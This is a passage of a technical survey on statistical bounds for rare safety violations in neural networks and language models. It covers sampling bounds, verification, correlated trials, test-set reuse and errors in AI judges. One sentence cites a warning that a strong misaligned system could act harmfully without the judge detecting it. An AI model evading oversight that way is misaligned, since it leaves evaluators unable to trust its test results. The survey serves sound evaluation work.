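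The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, and the original network may still have a violating input right next to x. A user who wants the protection has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which means running the network many times for each prediction. A larger σ raises the limit on the radius, but the added noise also hides more of the picture, so the smoothed classifier makes more mistakes. A Euclidean radius can also allow only small changes to each pixel. If an attacker alters all 784 pixels equally, a radius of 3.81σ lets each one change by only 0.14σ.

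Marzari and colleagues report that PT-LiRPA certifies input changes up to 2.26 times as large as those certified by randomized smoothing, though smoothing did better on one of their seven networks. The two methods' guarantees are about different classifiers, and only smoothing has a proof that covers every input within the radius.

### Random inputs with a worst-case check around each

A robustness certificate for one picture does not apply to other pictures. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, combine random sampling of pictures with a search around each one. For each sampled picture, they record how confident the network is in its label and the distance to the nearest picture with a different label. The distance comes from an attack or a formal verifier.

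A tester then picks a confidence threshold κ and a distance ρ. A violation is an input on which the network's confidence is at least κ, but some other input within distance ρ has a different label. If the sample contains no violations, then with 99% statistical confidence, fewer than 1% of the inputs that reach the threshold are violations. This takes 989,534 samples and requires that at least 1% of all inputs reach the threshold. With 31,635 samples, the limit is 5%, and at least 5% of all inputs must reach the threshold.

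The tester may choose κ and ρ after seeing the data, because the guarantee covers all pairs at once. At the stricter setting, this takes about 19 times as many samples as fixing one pair in advance, for which the zero-failure formula gives about 53,000. The largest network tested had about 9.5 million weights.

How much the guarantee covers depends on the check around each input. A formal verifier gives a distance within which the network's label cannot change, so the guarantee covers the worst case around most inputs. Blohm and colleagues used a verifier on networks of up to about 1.7 million weights. For the largest networks they relied on an attack, which gives only an upper limit on that distance, since a better attack might find a closer input with a different label. In that case, the guarantee is only that this attack seldom succeeds within ρ on confident inputs.

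The paper checked the guarantees on separate test images, and 211 of 230 runs were consistent with them. The worst measured violation rate was 1.7%, where the guaranteed rate was below 1%. The samples were validation images with added noise, so their distribution did not exactly match that of the test images. The paper suggests this mismatch as one reason for the failures.

### Bounding p by dividing the input space

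Other methods aim for bounds on p that hold with certainty. Computing p exactly is intractable in general. Marzari and colleagues cite a proof that counting a network's violating inputs is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Even guaranteeing an estimate within a constant factor would require distinguishing zero violations from one, which is the formal verification problem and is already NP-hard. Sampling avoids this difficulty because it bounds only the absolute error, and only with some probability.

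Branch and bound narrows p down gradually. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, start with the whole input space and use linear relaxation to try to prove that it contains only violations or none. If neither proof succeeds, the algorithm splits the space and tries each part, taking the most probable undecided part first. At any moment,

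total probability of parts proved all-violating ≤ p ≤ 1 − total probability of parts proved clean.

If the clean parts hold 95% of the probability and the all-violating parts 1%, then p lies between 1% and 5%. These bounds are certain, apart from rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. The input distribution must have a formula from which the probability of a box can be computed, which rules out most collections of real photographs or text.

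On a set of ACAS Xu problems, the algorithm took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. The algorithm's test problems all had between one and eight inputs. Halving every input range once produces 32 boxes for a problem with five inputs, and each further input doubles that number.

In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) choose the cuts more carefully. They draw random inputs, keep mainly those near the boundary between clean and violating inputs, and fit a decision tree that divides the space along that boundary. CROWN then has to prove each box clean or violating, so an unlucky sample can slow the method down but can't make its bounds false.

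For one ACAS Xu network with bell-curve noise on its inputs, the method showed in 47 seconds that p is at most 1.5%. Basic branch and bound had not finished after two hours, but this version always split a box along its longest side, and Boetius and colleagues found that another rule works better. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on p ranged from 0.08 to 0.65, and the widest bounds narrow down p very little.

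The main advantage of these methods is certainty, since sampling gives tighter bounds with less computation. About 900 random inputs without a violation would also have supported the 1.5% bound, with a one-in-a-million chance of error.

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) handles images by splitting on neurons instead of inputs. Each neuron in these networks outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. Fixing the sign of a neuron's input makes that neuron linear, and once all the uncertain signs are fixed, the network's output is a linear function of the image. Each branch is then a set of linear inequalities, and its probability is the chance that a random input satisfies all of them.

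They tested whether a classifier keeps its label with probability of at least 95% when random noise is added to a picture. Each problem had a two-minute limit. On a network for handwritten digits with six hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, BaB-prob settled 93% of the problems, compared with 10% for the method of Boetius and colleagues. On ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, splitting the inputs settled 92% of the problems, compared with 48% for BaB-prob.

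| Method | What it splits | Inputs in the tests | What it samples for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boetius and colleagues | Input ranges | 1 to 8 | Nothing |
| Li and colleagues | Input ranges | 5 to 9 | Choosing where to cut |
| Wang and Tsiotras | Signs of neurons | 2 to 3,072 | Estimating the probability of each branch |

With hundreds of inputs, computing the probability of a set of linear inequalities takes too long, so Wang and Tsiotras estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling. Their answers are statistical, with confidence above 99.99% on nearly all problems. A plain test can reach the same confidence that p is below 5% with 180 noisy pictures, provided none of them changes the label. It needs more pictures if p is close to 5%, but it doesn't require access to the network's internals.

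## Dependent trials and reused test sets

The zero-failure formula and the Clopper-Pearson bound assume that each trial is an independent draw from the input distribution and that nobody chose or changed the network based on the test results. Real tests often violate both assumptions. Testers send the same prompt many times or build a thousand prompts from twenty templates, and developers keep whichever version of a network did best, or repair a network and run the same test again.

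### Many answers to few prompts

Model B always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest. A tester draws 100 prompts and samples 1,000 answers to each. With probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, the sample contains none of the failing prompts, so none of the 100,000 answers is a failure. The zero-failure formula with n = 100,000 then gives an upper bound of 0.00003, which is more than 300 times lower than the true failure rate of 0.01. Sampling a million answers per prompt would not change this 37% probability.

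The variance of a single trial is Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)], a part between prompts and a part within them. If the tester draws N prompts and m answers to each, averaging the answers to a prompt divides the second part by m, and averaging over N independent prompts divides both parts by N:

Var(p̂) = Var(q)/N + E[q(1 − q)]/(Nm).

Only more prompts can reduce the first term, while repeats also reduce the second.

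Let ρ = Var(q)/(p(1 − p)), the share of a single trial's variance that lies between prompts. It is also the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. Substituting it gives

Var(p̂) = [p(1 − p)/(Nm)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance that Nm independent trials would give, and the second is called the design effect. Dividing Nm by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials, which never exceeds N/ρ however large m is. ρ ranges from 0, when every prompt has the same q and repeats are as informative as new prompts, to 1, when every prompt either always or never fails and repeats add no information.

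Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured ρ for language models that write code. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompt wordings. Among the 14 models with comparable settings, the median ρ was 0.744. At that ρ, five runs on each of the 99 problems are equivalent to about 125 independent trials, and unlimited runs would be equivalent to 133. On average, each model got the same result every time, pass or fail, on about 80% of the problems. These figures come from one fairly low temperature and a task on which failures are common, so ρ could be quite different for rare safety violations.

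A tester who doesn't know ρ can compute a valid bound by scoring each prompt with the share of its answers that are violations. The scores are independent and have mean p, so the Chernoff bound applies with n = N. If every answer to a hundred prompts is clean, the bound is 0.030, whether the tester drew one answer per prompt or a thousand.

### Dividing a budget between prompts and repeats

If the budget is a fixed number of answers, R = Nm, the variance is

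(m Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)])/R,

which grows with m unless every prompt has the same q. One answer per prompt is therefore best. Mahmud and colleagues prove this for their code agents and follow it, running each agent once on each of 20 randomly rewritten copies of a program.

New prompts may cost more than new answers, for instance if an expert has to write them. Let a prompt cost c_p and an answer c_g. The tester can then afford N = B/(c_p + mc_g) prompts with a budget of B, and has to minimise

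(Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]/m) × (c_p + mc_g).

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

m* = √((1 − ρ)c_p/(ρc_g)).

With ρ = 0.744, five answers per prompt are best when a prompt costs about 73 times as much as an answer. Zhou and colleagues, using a slightly different estimate of the ratio, write that repetition starts to help once a prompt costs more than about 3.5 answers. At that point m* passes 1, but m has to be a whole number, so a second answer reduces the variance only when a prompt costs more than about 7 answers.

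Repeats can divide the variance by at most 1/ρ. In Miller's example, the difficulty of the questions is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so ρ is 1/3 and repeats can remove two thirds of the variance. For the median model of Zhou and colleagues, repeats can remove only a quarter, which narrows a confidence interval by 14%. Two or three answers per prompt are still useful in a pilot, because a tester can't estimate ρ from single answers.

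Lowering the temperature does not avoid the limit. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, which removes the variance within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4.

### Claims about these prompts and claims about new ones

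The same clean answers can support a much stronger claim about the tested prompts alone. With the prompts fixed, the chance that every answer is clean is the product of (1 − qᵢ)ᵐ over the N prompts. A product of numbers with a given average is largest when they are all equal, so this chance is at most (1 − q̄)^(Nm), where q̄ is the average of the qᵢ. The zero-failure formula therefore holds for q̄ with n = Nm. In the opening example, 100,000 clean answers show with 95% confidence that q̄ is below 0.00003 for those 100 prompts. For new prompts from the same source, the bound is 0.030, a thousand times larger.

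When violations are common enough for the bell curve to apply, a single interval for p computed from all the pooled answers has the wrong width for both claims. For new prompts, it is too narrow by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), because it ignores the correlation. For the fixed prompts, it is too wide by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ), because it counts differences between prompts as sampling error, even though anyone who repeats the test will use the same prompts. With ρ = 0.744 and m = 5, both factors are almost exactly 2, and Zhou and colleagues measured medians of 2.05 and 1.96. The two factors happen to match because each prompt was run five times. With 20 runs, the pooled interval would be nearly four times too narrow for new prompts and still twice too wide for the fixed ones.

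Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, cites this result and constructs intervals for fixed benchmarks. In Ye's extreme case, a model always solves half the problems and never solves the others. Its score is exactly 50% in every run, yet the pooled formula assigns it the largest possible variance. Ye's intervals have at least their stated coverage for any set of per-problem probabilities and any number of runs. Bootstrap intervals, which Ye describes as the default in practice, fell short of their stated coverage in 41 of 135 simulated settings. On real data with up to 128 runs per problem, however, Ye's intervals were wider than those from an older method that is only approximately valid.

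Ye also considers the share of problems that a model has any chance of solving. For violations, the equivalent is the share of prompts on which a model has any chance of failing. Repeated answers give a useful bound on this share only from below, because a prompt with no violations so far may still have a tiny, nonzero q.

Mahmud and colleagues restrict their conclusions to their fixed set of 54 programming tasks. Their largest result was a drop of 6.7 percentage points in one agent's success rate on 26 of the tasks. Three tasks account for about two thirds of that drop, so a different draw of tasks could easily have given a different figure. Even for the fixed set, the evidence is not overwhelming, because the margin from Hoeffding's inequality is 7 to 8 points, which is larger than the drop. Their finding that the drop is significant relies on bootstrap intervals. They say these may be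 somewhat too narrow, because a task whose 20 runs all succeed or all fail adds nothing to the resampling variation.

### Templates, documents and clustered errors

Different prompts can be correlated too, if they share a template or a source document. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which economists and other social scientists use for such data. For n scores sᵢ in groups, with average s̄, it is

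SE = (1/n) √(Σ (sum of sᵢ − s̄ within the group)²),

where the outer sum runs over the groups. Adding the deviations within a group before squaring them means that violations which tend to occur together increase the error. If each group holds one prompt, the formula gives the ordinary standard error.

The correction can be large. Miller computed both errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

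| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error divided by ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 questions, each in several languages | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 |

Since the variance grows with the square of that ratio, the 9,622 questions in DROP give about as precise an estimate as 1,030 independent ones would. Miller advises reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions.

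The clustered error corrects for correlation, but it still relies on the central limit theorem, which requires a large number of groups with failures. If a test has no failures, the clustered error is zero, like the ordinary one. Suppose a tester writes 100 templates with 10 prompts each, and the model fails on all 10 prompts from one template and on no others. The estimated failure rate is 1%. The ordinary standard error gives a 95% upper bound of 1.5%, and the clustered error raises it to 2.6%. If templates fail completely or not at all, the test is equivalent to 100 trials with one failure, for which the Clopper-Pearson bound is 4.7%. A model that failed on 2.6% of templates would show at most one failing template in about a quarter of such tests, so the clustered bound falls well short of 95% confidence.

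For rare violations, it is safer to count each group of prompts as one trial. The tester can use one prompt from each template, or score each template by its share of violations and apply the Chernoff bound with the number of templates as n. Either way, the tester must have drawn the templates at random from the population the claim covers.

### Choosing the best of several systems

Developers save many versions of a network, called checkpoints, during training and often keep the one with the best test result. On average, that result overstates the checkpoint's performance, because the choice favours luck as well as quality. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect on 75 training runs with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. They split the test questions into random halves, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one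 half, and compared it with the final checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 percentage points more accurate on the half used for choosing but only 0.05 points more accurate on the other half, so almost all of the apparent gain was luck.

Public rankings have the same problem. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size by repeatedly drawing smaller samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranking the models again on each sample, and recording how far the top model's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 software tasks, they estimated that the leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Subtracting this average bias gives a corrected estimate of the score, not a confidence bound.

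Selecting a checkpoint by its test result can invalidate the guarantee when violations are rare. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have p slightly above 0.001, and a developer tests each on 2,995 inputs and keeps one that produces no violations. Each checkpoint has a 5% chance of producing none. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one produces none is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the developer would then wrongly report that its p is below 0.001.

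The union bound repairs this. With an error probability of δ/20 for each test, the developer may keep any checkpoint, and the number of clean trials becomes

n = ln(0.05/20)/ln(0.999) = 5,989,

twice the original 2,995. A thousand candidates would need 9,899. All the candidates can share one set of inputs, since the union bound allows dependent results. The same division of δ covers one network tested against many rules, as with the seven kinds of document error.

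The other solution is to choose on one set of inputs and test the winner on another, which takes 2,995 new trials however many candidates there were. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, develop a version of this for automatically tuned prompts. They freeze a shortlist of prompts, split a separate pool of questions many times, and use one part of each split to weight the prompts and the other to score them. The weights are proportional to e^s, where s is a prompt's score between 0 and 1. A prompt that scores 80% therefore gets only 1.22 times the weight of one that scores 60%, so the final score is close to a plain average over the shortlist. A developer who intends to use only the best prompt needs that prompt's own score, which a single split provides.

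### Parameters fitted on the test samples

Sometimes the tester adjusts a number, such as a safety threshold, until every test sample complies. This amounts to choosing among infinitely many candidates, so dividing δ by their number is impossible. Scenario optimization provides a sample size for this case. If the tester fits d parameters so that all n samples satisfy the rule, then p is at most p₀ with confidence 1 − δ provided that

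n ≥ (1/p₀) × (e/(e − 1)) × (ln(1/δ) + d),

where e is 2.718. The method requires the rule to be convex in the fitted parameters, which means roughly that any mixture of two settings that satisfy a sample also satisfies it. In such problems at most d of the samples determine the best setting, and the others act almost like a fresh test of it. A network's weights don't meet the convexity requirement, so the formula can't justify retraining on the test inputs.

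In SAVER, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues offer this method as an alternative to the inequality that needed 3,800,452 samples. They fit a single parameter, the distance by which to enlarge or shrink the permitted region so that it just contains every sampled output. With d = 1, p₀ = 0.001 and 99.9% confidence, the formula gives 12,510 samples, which is still nearly twice as many as needed. A single parameter of this kind is the largest value in the sample and therefore a Wilks tolerance limit, so the 6,905 samples of a zero-failure test are enough.

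The smaller sample produces a much looser region. In their example, the network's inputs occasionally take enormous values, and the original region is a disc of radius 20,000. Scenario optimization reduces the radius only to about 16,200, because the disc must contain even the most extreme of the 12,510 outputs. With the larger sample, the toolbox can leave out the most extreme 0.1% of outputs, and the radius falls to about 770. The stated guarantee for this smaller disc is too strong, because the disc leaves out 0.1% of the samples and the inequality adds a margin of another 0.1%, so the test shows only that p is at most 0.2%.

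### Feedback, repairs and fresh samples

Suppose a chatbot with p = 1% fails on 30 of 2,995 test prompts. The developer adds a filter that recognises those 30 prompts and returns a stock refusal. A second run on the same prompts has no failures, and the zero-failure formula gives a bound of 0.1%, but the chatbot still fails on about 1% of new prompts. Real repairs are usually less crude, but any repair guided by the test inputs may work better on those inputs than on new ones.

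The effect can be strong even when nobody intends it. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes. The labels were also random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They selected 500 attributes that were correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined them into a simple classifier. The test set influenced only the selection of attributes, but this raised the classifier's accuracy on that set to over 63%.

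*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) points out that the plain union bound does not apply here, because each new model depends on the results of the earlier ones. Dwork and colleagues instead count all the possible feedback the developer could have received. Feedback that fits in b bits can take at most 2ᵇ values, and each value leads to one next model. The list of these models does not depend on the test set, so a union bound over all of them holds.

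Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, apply this to developers who submit a new model every day and learn only whether it passed. After H submissions there are at most 2ᴴ sequences of results, so they replace δ with δ/2ᴴ. For a margin of 0.01 and an error probability of 0.0001, the sample sizes from Hoeffding's inequality are:

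| Use of the test set | Labelled examples |
|---|---|
| One model | 46,052 |
| 32 models, with no results released | 63,380 |
| 32 models, with pass or fail released each time | 156,955 |
| 32 models, with a new test set for each | about 2 million |

If testing ends at the first pass, the test set can be much smaller. A developer who is still submitting models has seen only failures, so only one sequence of results is possible before each submission. It is then enough to divide δ by the number of submissions, and 5,989 inputs are sufficient for up to 20 attempts to show that p is below 0.001. This holds only if the developer learns nothing from each failed test except that the model failed. The software by Renggli and colleagues has a setting that requires a new test set after the first pass.

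Most developers want to see the input that caused a failure, and this makes reuse expensive. Suppose that one input in the test fails, the developer repairs the model using that input alone, and the repaired model passes on all the others. Any of the n inputs could have been the one revealed, so the union bound has n terms, and the condition is

n(1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ δ.

For p₀ = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this takes about 12,400 inputs. Two separate tests at δ/2 would take 3,688 inputs each, or 7,376 in total, and the developer could study every failure in the first. If the repair uses ten revealed inputs, the same argument requires about 103,000 inputs, while the fresh test still needs 3,688.

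Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable test set that limits how much information about the test data leaks out. An algorithm compares each result on the training data with the one on the test data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training result. Otherwise, it returns the test result with some random noise. This prevented the false 63% in the experiment with random labels, but the tolerance was 0.04. The number of examples needed grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the tolerance, so the method is of little use for showing that p is below 0.001.

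All of these corrections require a limit on how much the developer has learned from the test set. No such limit exists when developers have read the test prompts, when the prompts may have been in the training data, or when nobody recorded how many earlier versions were run on the same test. All three can be true of a published list such as AdvBench. In any of these cases, only fresh samples give a valid bound. They must stay hidden until the system is final, and any later repair requires a new set.

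Fresh samples are easy to get when a program generates the inputs, as in a simulator, because the tester can just run it again. They take more work when people must write or label them. Renggli and colleagues estimate that two to four engineers can label 30,000 to 60,000 examples in a day, at two seconds each, and they suggest giving each used test set to the developers to help build the next version. The old inputs remain useful for checking that a repair worked, and a violation on one of them is still a real violation.

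## Errors in labelling what counts as a violation

All the bounds so far apply to the rate at which the judge flags trials as violations. If the judge makes mistakes, this rate can be ten times the rate of true violations, or far below it. More trials make the estimate of the flagged rate more precise but don't correct the judge's mistakes. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, prove a version of this for a company choosing among several customer-service systems. If the judge's bias differs between the systems, no number of machine scores can guarantee finding the best one.

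Let p now be the probability of a true violation, and let g be the flagged rate, the probability that the judge flags a random trial. The judge's sensitivity, r, is the share of true violations that it flags, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of clean trials that it flags. A trial is a true violation with probability p, and the judge then flags it with probability r. Otherwise the judge flags it with probability f. Hence

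g = pr + (1 − p)f.

### False alarms when violations are rare

Suppose that the true violation rate is p = 0.0001, the judge's sensitivity is r = 0.9 and its false positive rate is f = 0.001. The flagged rate is then g = 0.00009 + 0.00100 = 0.00109, about eleven times p. In a million trials, the judge would be expected to flag 90 of the 100 true violations and about 1,000 clean trials, so about 92% of its flags would be false. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would increase the flagged rate only to about 0.00110.

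The false-positive rate matters this much because nearly every trial is clean. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses language models to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its policies. With a true rate of 0.1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about half of the flags are false, so Pinterest tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives. Misses and false alarms cancel when the true rate p equals f/(1 − r + f), which is about 1% for the judge above. The flagged rate overestimates p when violations are rarer than this and underestimates it when they are more common.

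Below that point, an upper bound on g is also a valid upper bound on p, but false alarms count against good networks. With f = 0.001, a network that never breaks the rule has only a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a flag.

Real safety judges can be much worse than this. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a safeguard for language models that accept audio, checked its judge against people who labelled 500 answers without seeing the judge's labels. The judge had flagged 43 of the 314 safe answers (14%) and missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones (1.6%). The paper concludes that its published attack success rates are upper bounds, which is right for any true rate below about 89% if the judge's error rates are the same elsewhere. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests language models on human rights, three of the four judges instead missed more violations than they wrongly flagged, one of them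 by as much as twenty to one.

### Missed violations after a test with no flags

Suppose a judge misses half of all violations and never flags a clean trial. If a violation occurs with probability p, the judge flags a trial with probability p/2. Running 2,995 trials without a flag then gives an upper bound of 0.001 on p/2, and so 0.002 on p. Lowering the bound on p to 0.001 takes 5,990 trials without a flag. In general, if the judge has sensitivity r, the probability g that it flags a trial is at least pr, so dividing an upper bound on g by r gives an upper bound on p.

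The tester has to estimate the sensitivity r from known violations, which may be scarce. Suppose the judge catches 10 of 20 known violations, and the tester splits a 5% error probability equally between the bounds on r and g. The lower bound on r is then 0.27, and the upper bound on g after 2,995 trials is 0.00123, which gives an upper bound on p of 0.0045.

Even this assumes that the judge catches unknown violations as often as known ones. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently strong misaligned system could behave harmfully without being detected. If a judge never recognises some kind of violation, a million trials without a flag provide no evidence about how often it occurs.

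### Inverting the formula

Solving the formula for p gives

p = (g − f)/(r − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It requires a judge that flags a higher fraction of violations than of clean trials, and it works well if most flags are correct. But in the rare case above, subtracting 0.001 from 0.00109 leaves only 0.00009, so a small error in f changes the estimate a lot. If the tester thinks f is 0.0009, the estimate is 0.00021, about twice the true value, and if the tester thinks f is 0.0011, the estimate is negative.

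Calibration sets are often far too small to measure f this precisely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different peer reviews are similar. The model wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs in the calibration set, which gives a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for f from 0.7% to 9.0%. That interval may be adequate for estimating how often a common outcome occurs, but it is too wide to be useful for a rare one.

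If people label m₁ true violations and m₀ clean trials to measure the judge's errors, and the judge labels n other trials, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[g(1 − g)/n + p²r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (r − f)².

When violations are rare, the last term in the numerator dominates. In the example, people would have to label about 12 million clean trials to reduce the standard error to 10% of p. They could get the same precision by labelling one million random trials and ignoring the judge.

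A guaranteed bound has the same problem. Suppose the judge flags 1,090 of a million trials and detects 90 of 100 known violations. People label 10,000 other random trials and find one violation and ten false flags. If each of the three rates gets a third of the 5% error probability, Clopper-Pearson bounds put the flag rate g below 0.00116, the false-flag rate f above 0.00045 and the detection rate r above 0.82. Together these give an upper bound of about 0.0009 on the violation rate p. The 10,000 human labels alone give a tighter bound of 0.00047.

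Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build a pass-or-fail test on this correction. They translate a limit p₀ on true violations into a limit f + (r − f)p₀ on flags, then lower that limit to allow for uncertainty in both samples. They also work out when the judge's labels make the test more powerful than human labels alone. When the true violation rate p is small and close to the limit, their condition is roughly f < r(2r − 1)p. A judge with a sensitivity r of 0.9 therefore needs a false-positive rate f below about 0.7p, and a judge that misses half of the violations never helps. Their main simulation used a limit of 25%, where the condition is much easier to meet. The test's guarantee on false passes relies on a normal approximation, which they say may lose precision when failures are rare.

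### Combining human and machine labels

Prediction-powered inference, which dates from 2023, does not need r or f. The judge labels n trials, and both the judge and people label m others. The estimate of p is

(share of the n trials flagged) + (violations found by people − flags)/m,

where the second term counts only the m trials with both labels. The first term has mean g and the second has mean p − g, so the estimate has mean p however bad the judge is.

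Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive its variance. With unlimited machine labels it is

[p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f − (p − g)²]/m.

The first two terms add up to the share of trials on which the judge and people disagree, which is 0.00101 in the rare case. The average of the human labels alone has a variance of p(1 − p)/m, or about 0.0001/m, so adding the judge makes the estimate's variance about ten times larger.

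A tuned version multiplies every machine label by a number λ, chosen to minimise the variance. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that with a good choice of λ its variance is never higher than that of an estimate from human labels alone. The table, calculated from the formulas of Chen and colleagues, shows how many human labels each method needs relative to using human labels alone, for p = 0.0001, r = 0.9 and unlimited machine labels.

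| False-positive rate | False flags | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 92% | 12.5 times | 10.1 times | 0.93 times |
| 0.0001 | 53% | 1.3 times | 1.1 times | 0.57 times |
| 0.00001 | 10% | 0.23 times | 0.20 times | 0.19 times |

A judge can thus replace most of the human labelling only if its false-positive rate is well below p. The tuned version also has to estimate λ. With p = 0.0001 and 1,000 human labels, people have a 90% chance of finding no violations. The estimated λ, the estimate of p and the width of its bell-curve interval are then all zero.

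The method also requires the m trials to be a random sample from the same distribution as the rest. Testers often break this requirement by collecting extra violations to measure sensitivity. If half of the human-labelled trials were violations, the estimate in the rare case would be about 0.05, or 500 times too high. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works with such a sample if r and f are the same in both sets, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

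According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work in this area also assumes that earlier results do not affect which items people label. Ao and colleagues drop this assumption. Their method uses the judge's score to set the chance that a person reviews an answer, then divides each correction by that chance. If people review every flagged answer and one in 300 of the others, each violation found among the others counts 300 times.

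Reviewing every flag removes the false alarms and takes 1,090 reviews per million trials in the example, but it doesn't catch the ten violations per million that the judge fails to flag. If people read 3,000 random unflagged answers and find no violations, the upper bound on the rate of missed violations is still 0.001, or 1,000 per million. Without an assumption about the judge's sensitivity, the rule of three applies to the number of unflagged answers that people read.

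Human reviewers also make labelling errors. Dobi and colleagues compared single reviewers' labels with labels agreed by experts. In one policy area, the best automated labellers had a false-positive rate 2.7 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's, so the reviewer's rate was at least 2.7%. The comparison set may have been unusually hard, but even a tenth of that rate would produce about 27 false positives for every real violation if p = 0.0001.

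### How the corrections perform with language-model judges

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested these corrections on exam questions with known answers. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, as correct or incorrect. On biology questions, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimates of this difference.

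| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Tuned prediction-powered | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw labels made the worse model look better, and correcting them with the same error rates for both models made this worse, giving 95% intervals entirely below zero. The judges marked Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma 3's. The correction divides by r − f, which was 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen but only 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma 3. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but widened the intervals to about 100 points. Prediction-powered inference gave the correct sign but overestimated the size of the difference. In mathematics, where the judges were better and the models nearly tied,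 its intervals contained the true difference.

Lee and colleagues had better results with the Rogan-Gladen correction. They used GPT-4.1-mini to judge which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, for six models. In each of 100 random splits, they measured the judge's errors on a tenth of the human labels. The 95% intervals contained the true share of wins in 95% to 99% of the splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average. Their error rates came from a random part of the same data, whereas Fiedler's worst results came from applying one model's error rates to another. Even so, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues examined on this task was accurate enough to beat the same number of human labels used alone.

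### RNN-ProVe and its error budget

A classifier can also select which trials belong in the test. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) presents RNN-ProVe, a tool that checks controllers with a memory, which is a list of numbers that depends on everything the controller has observed so far. For a given situation, such as being next to an obstacle, the tool estimates how often the controller would take a forbidden action across the memories it could really have.

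Most random lists of numbers could never arise as memories. RNN-ProVe therefore trains a classifier on memories recorded during the controller's training, draws random lists, and keeps those that the classifier accepts. The estimate is the share of kept lists that lead to a violation.

The tool divides its margin ε into the classifier's measured error ê, an allowance ε₁ for uncertainty in that measurement, and a sampling margin ε₂. It also divides δ into δ₁ for the classifier and δ₂ for the sampling. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number of validation examples, M, and of kept memories, N:

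M ≥ ln(2/δ₁)/(2ε₁²) and N ≥ ln(2/δ₂)/(2ε₂²).

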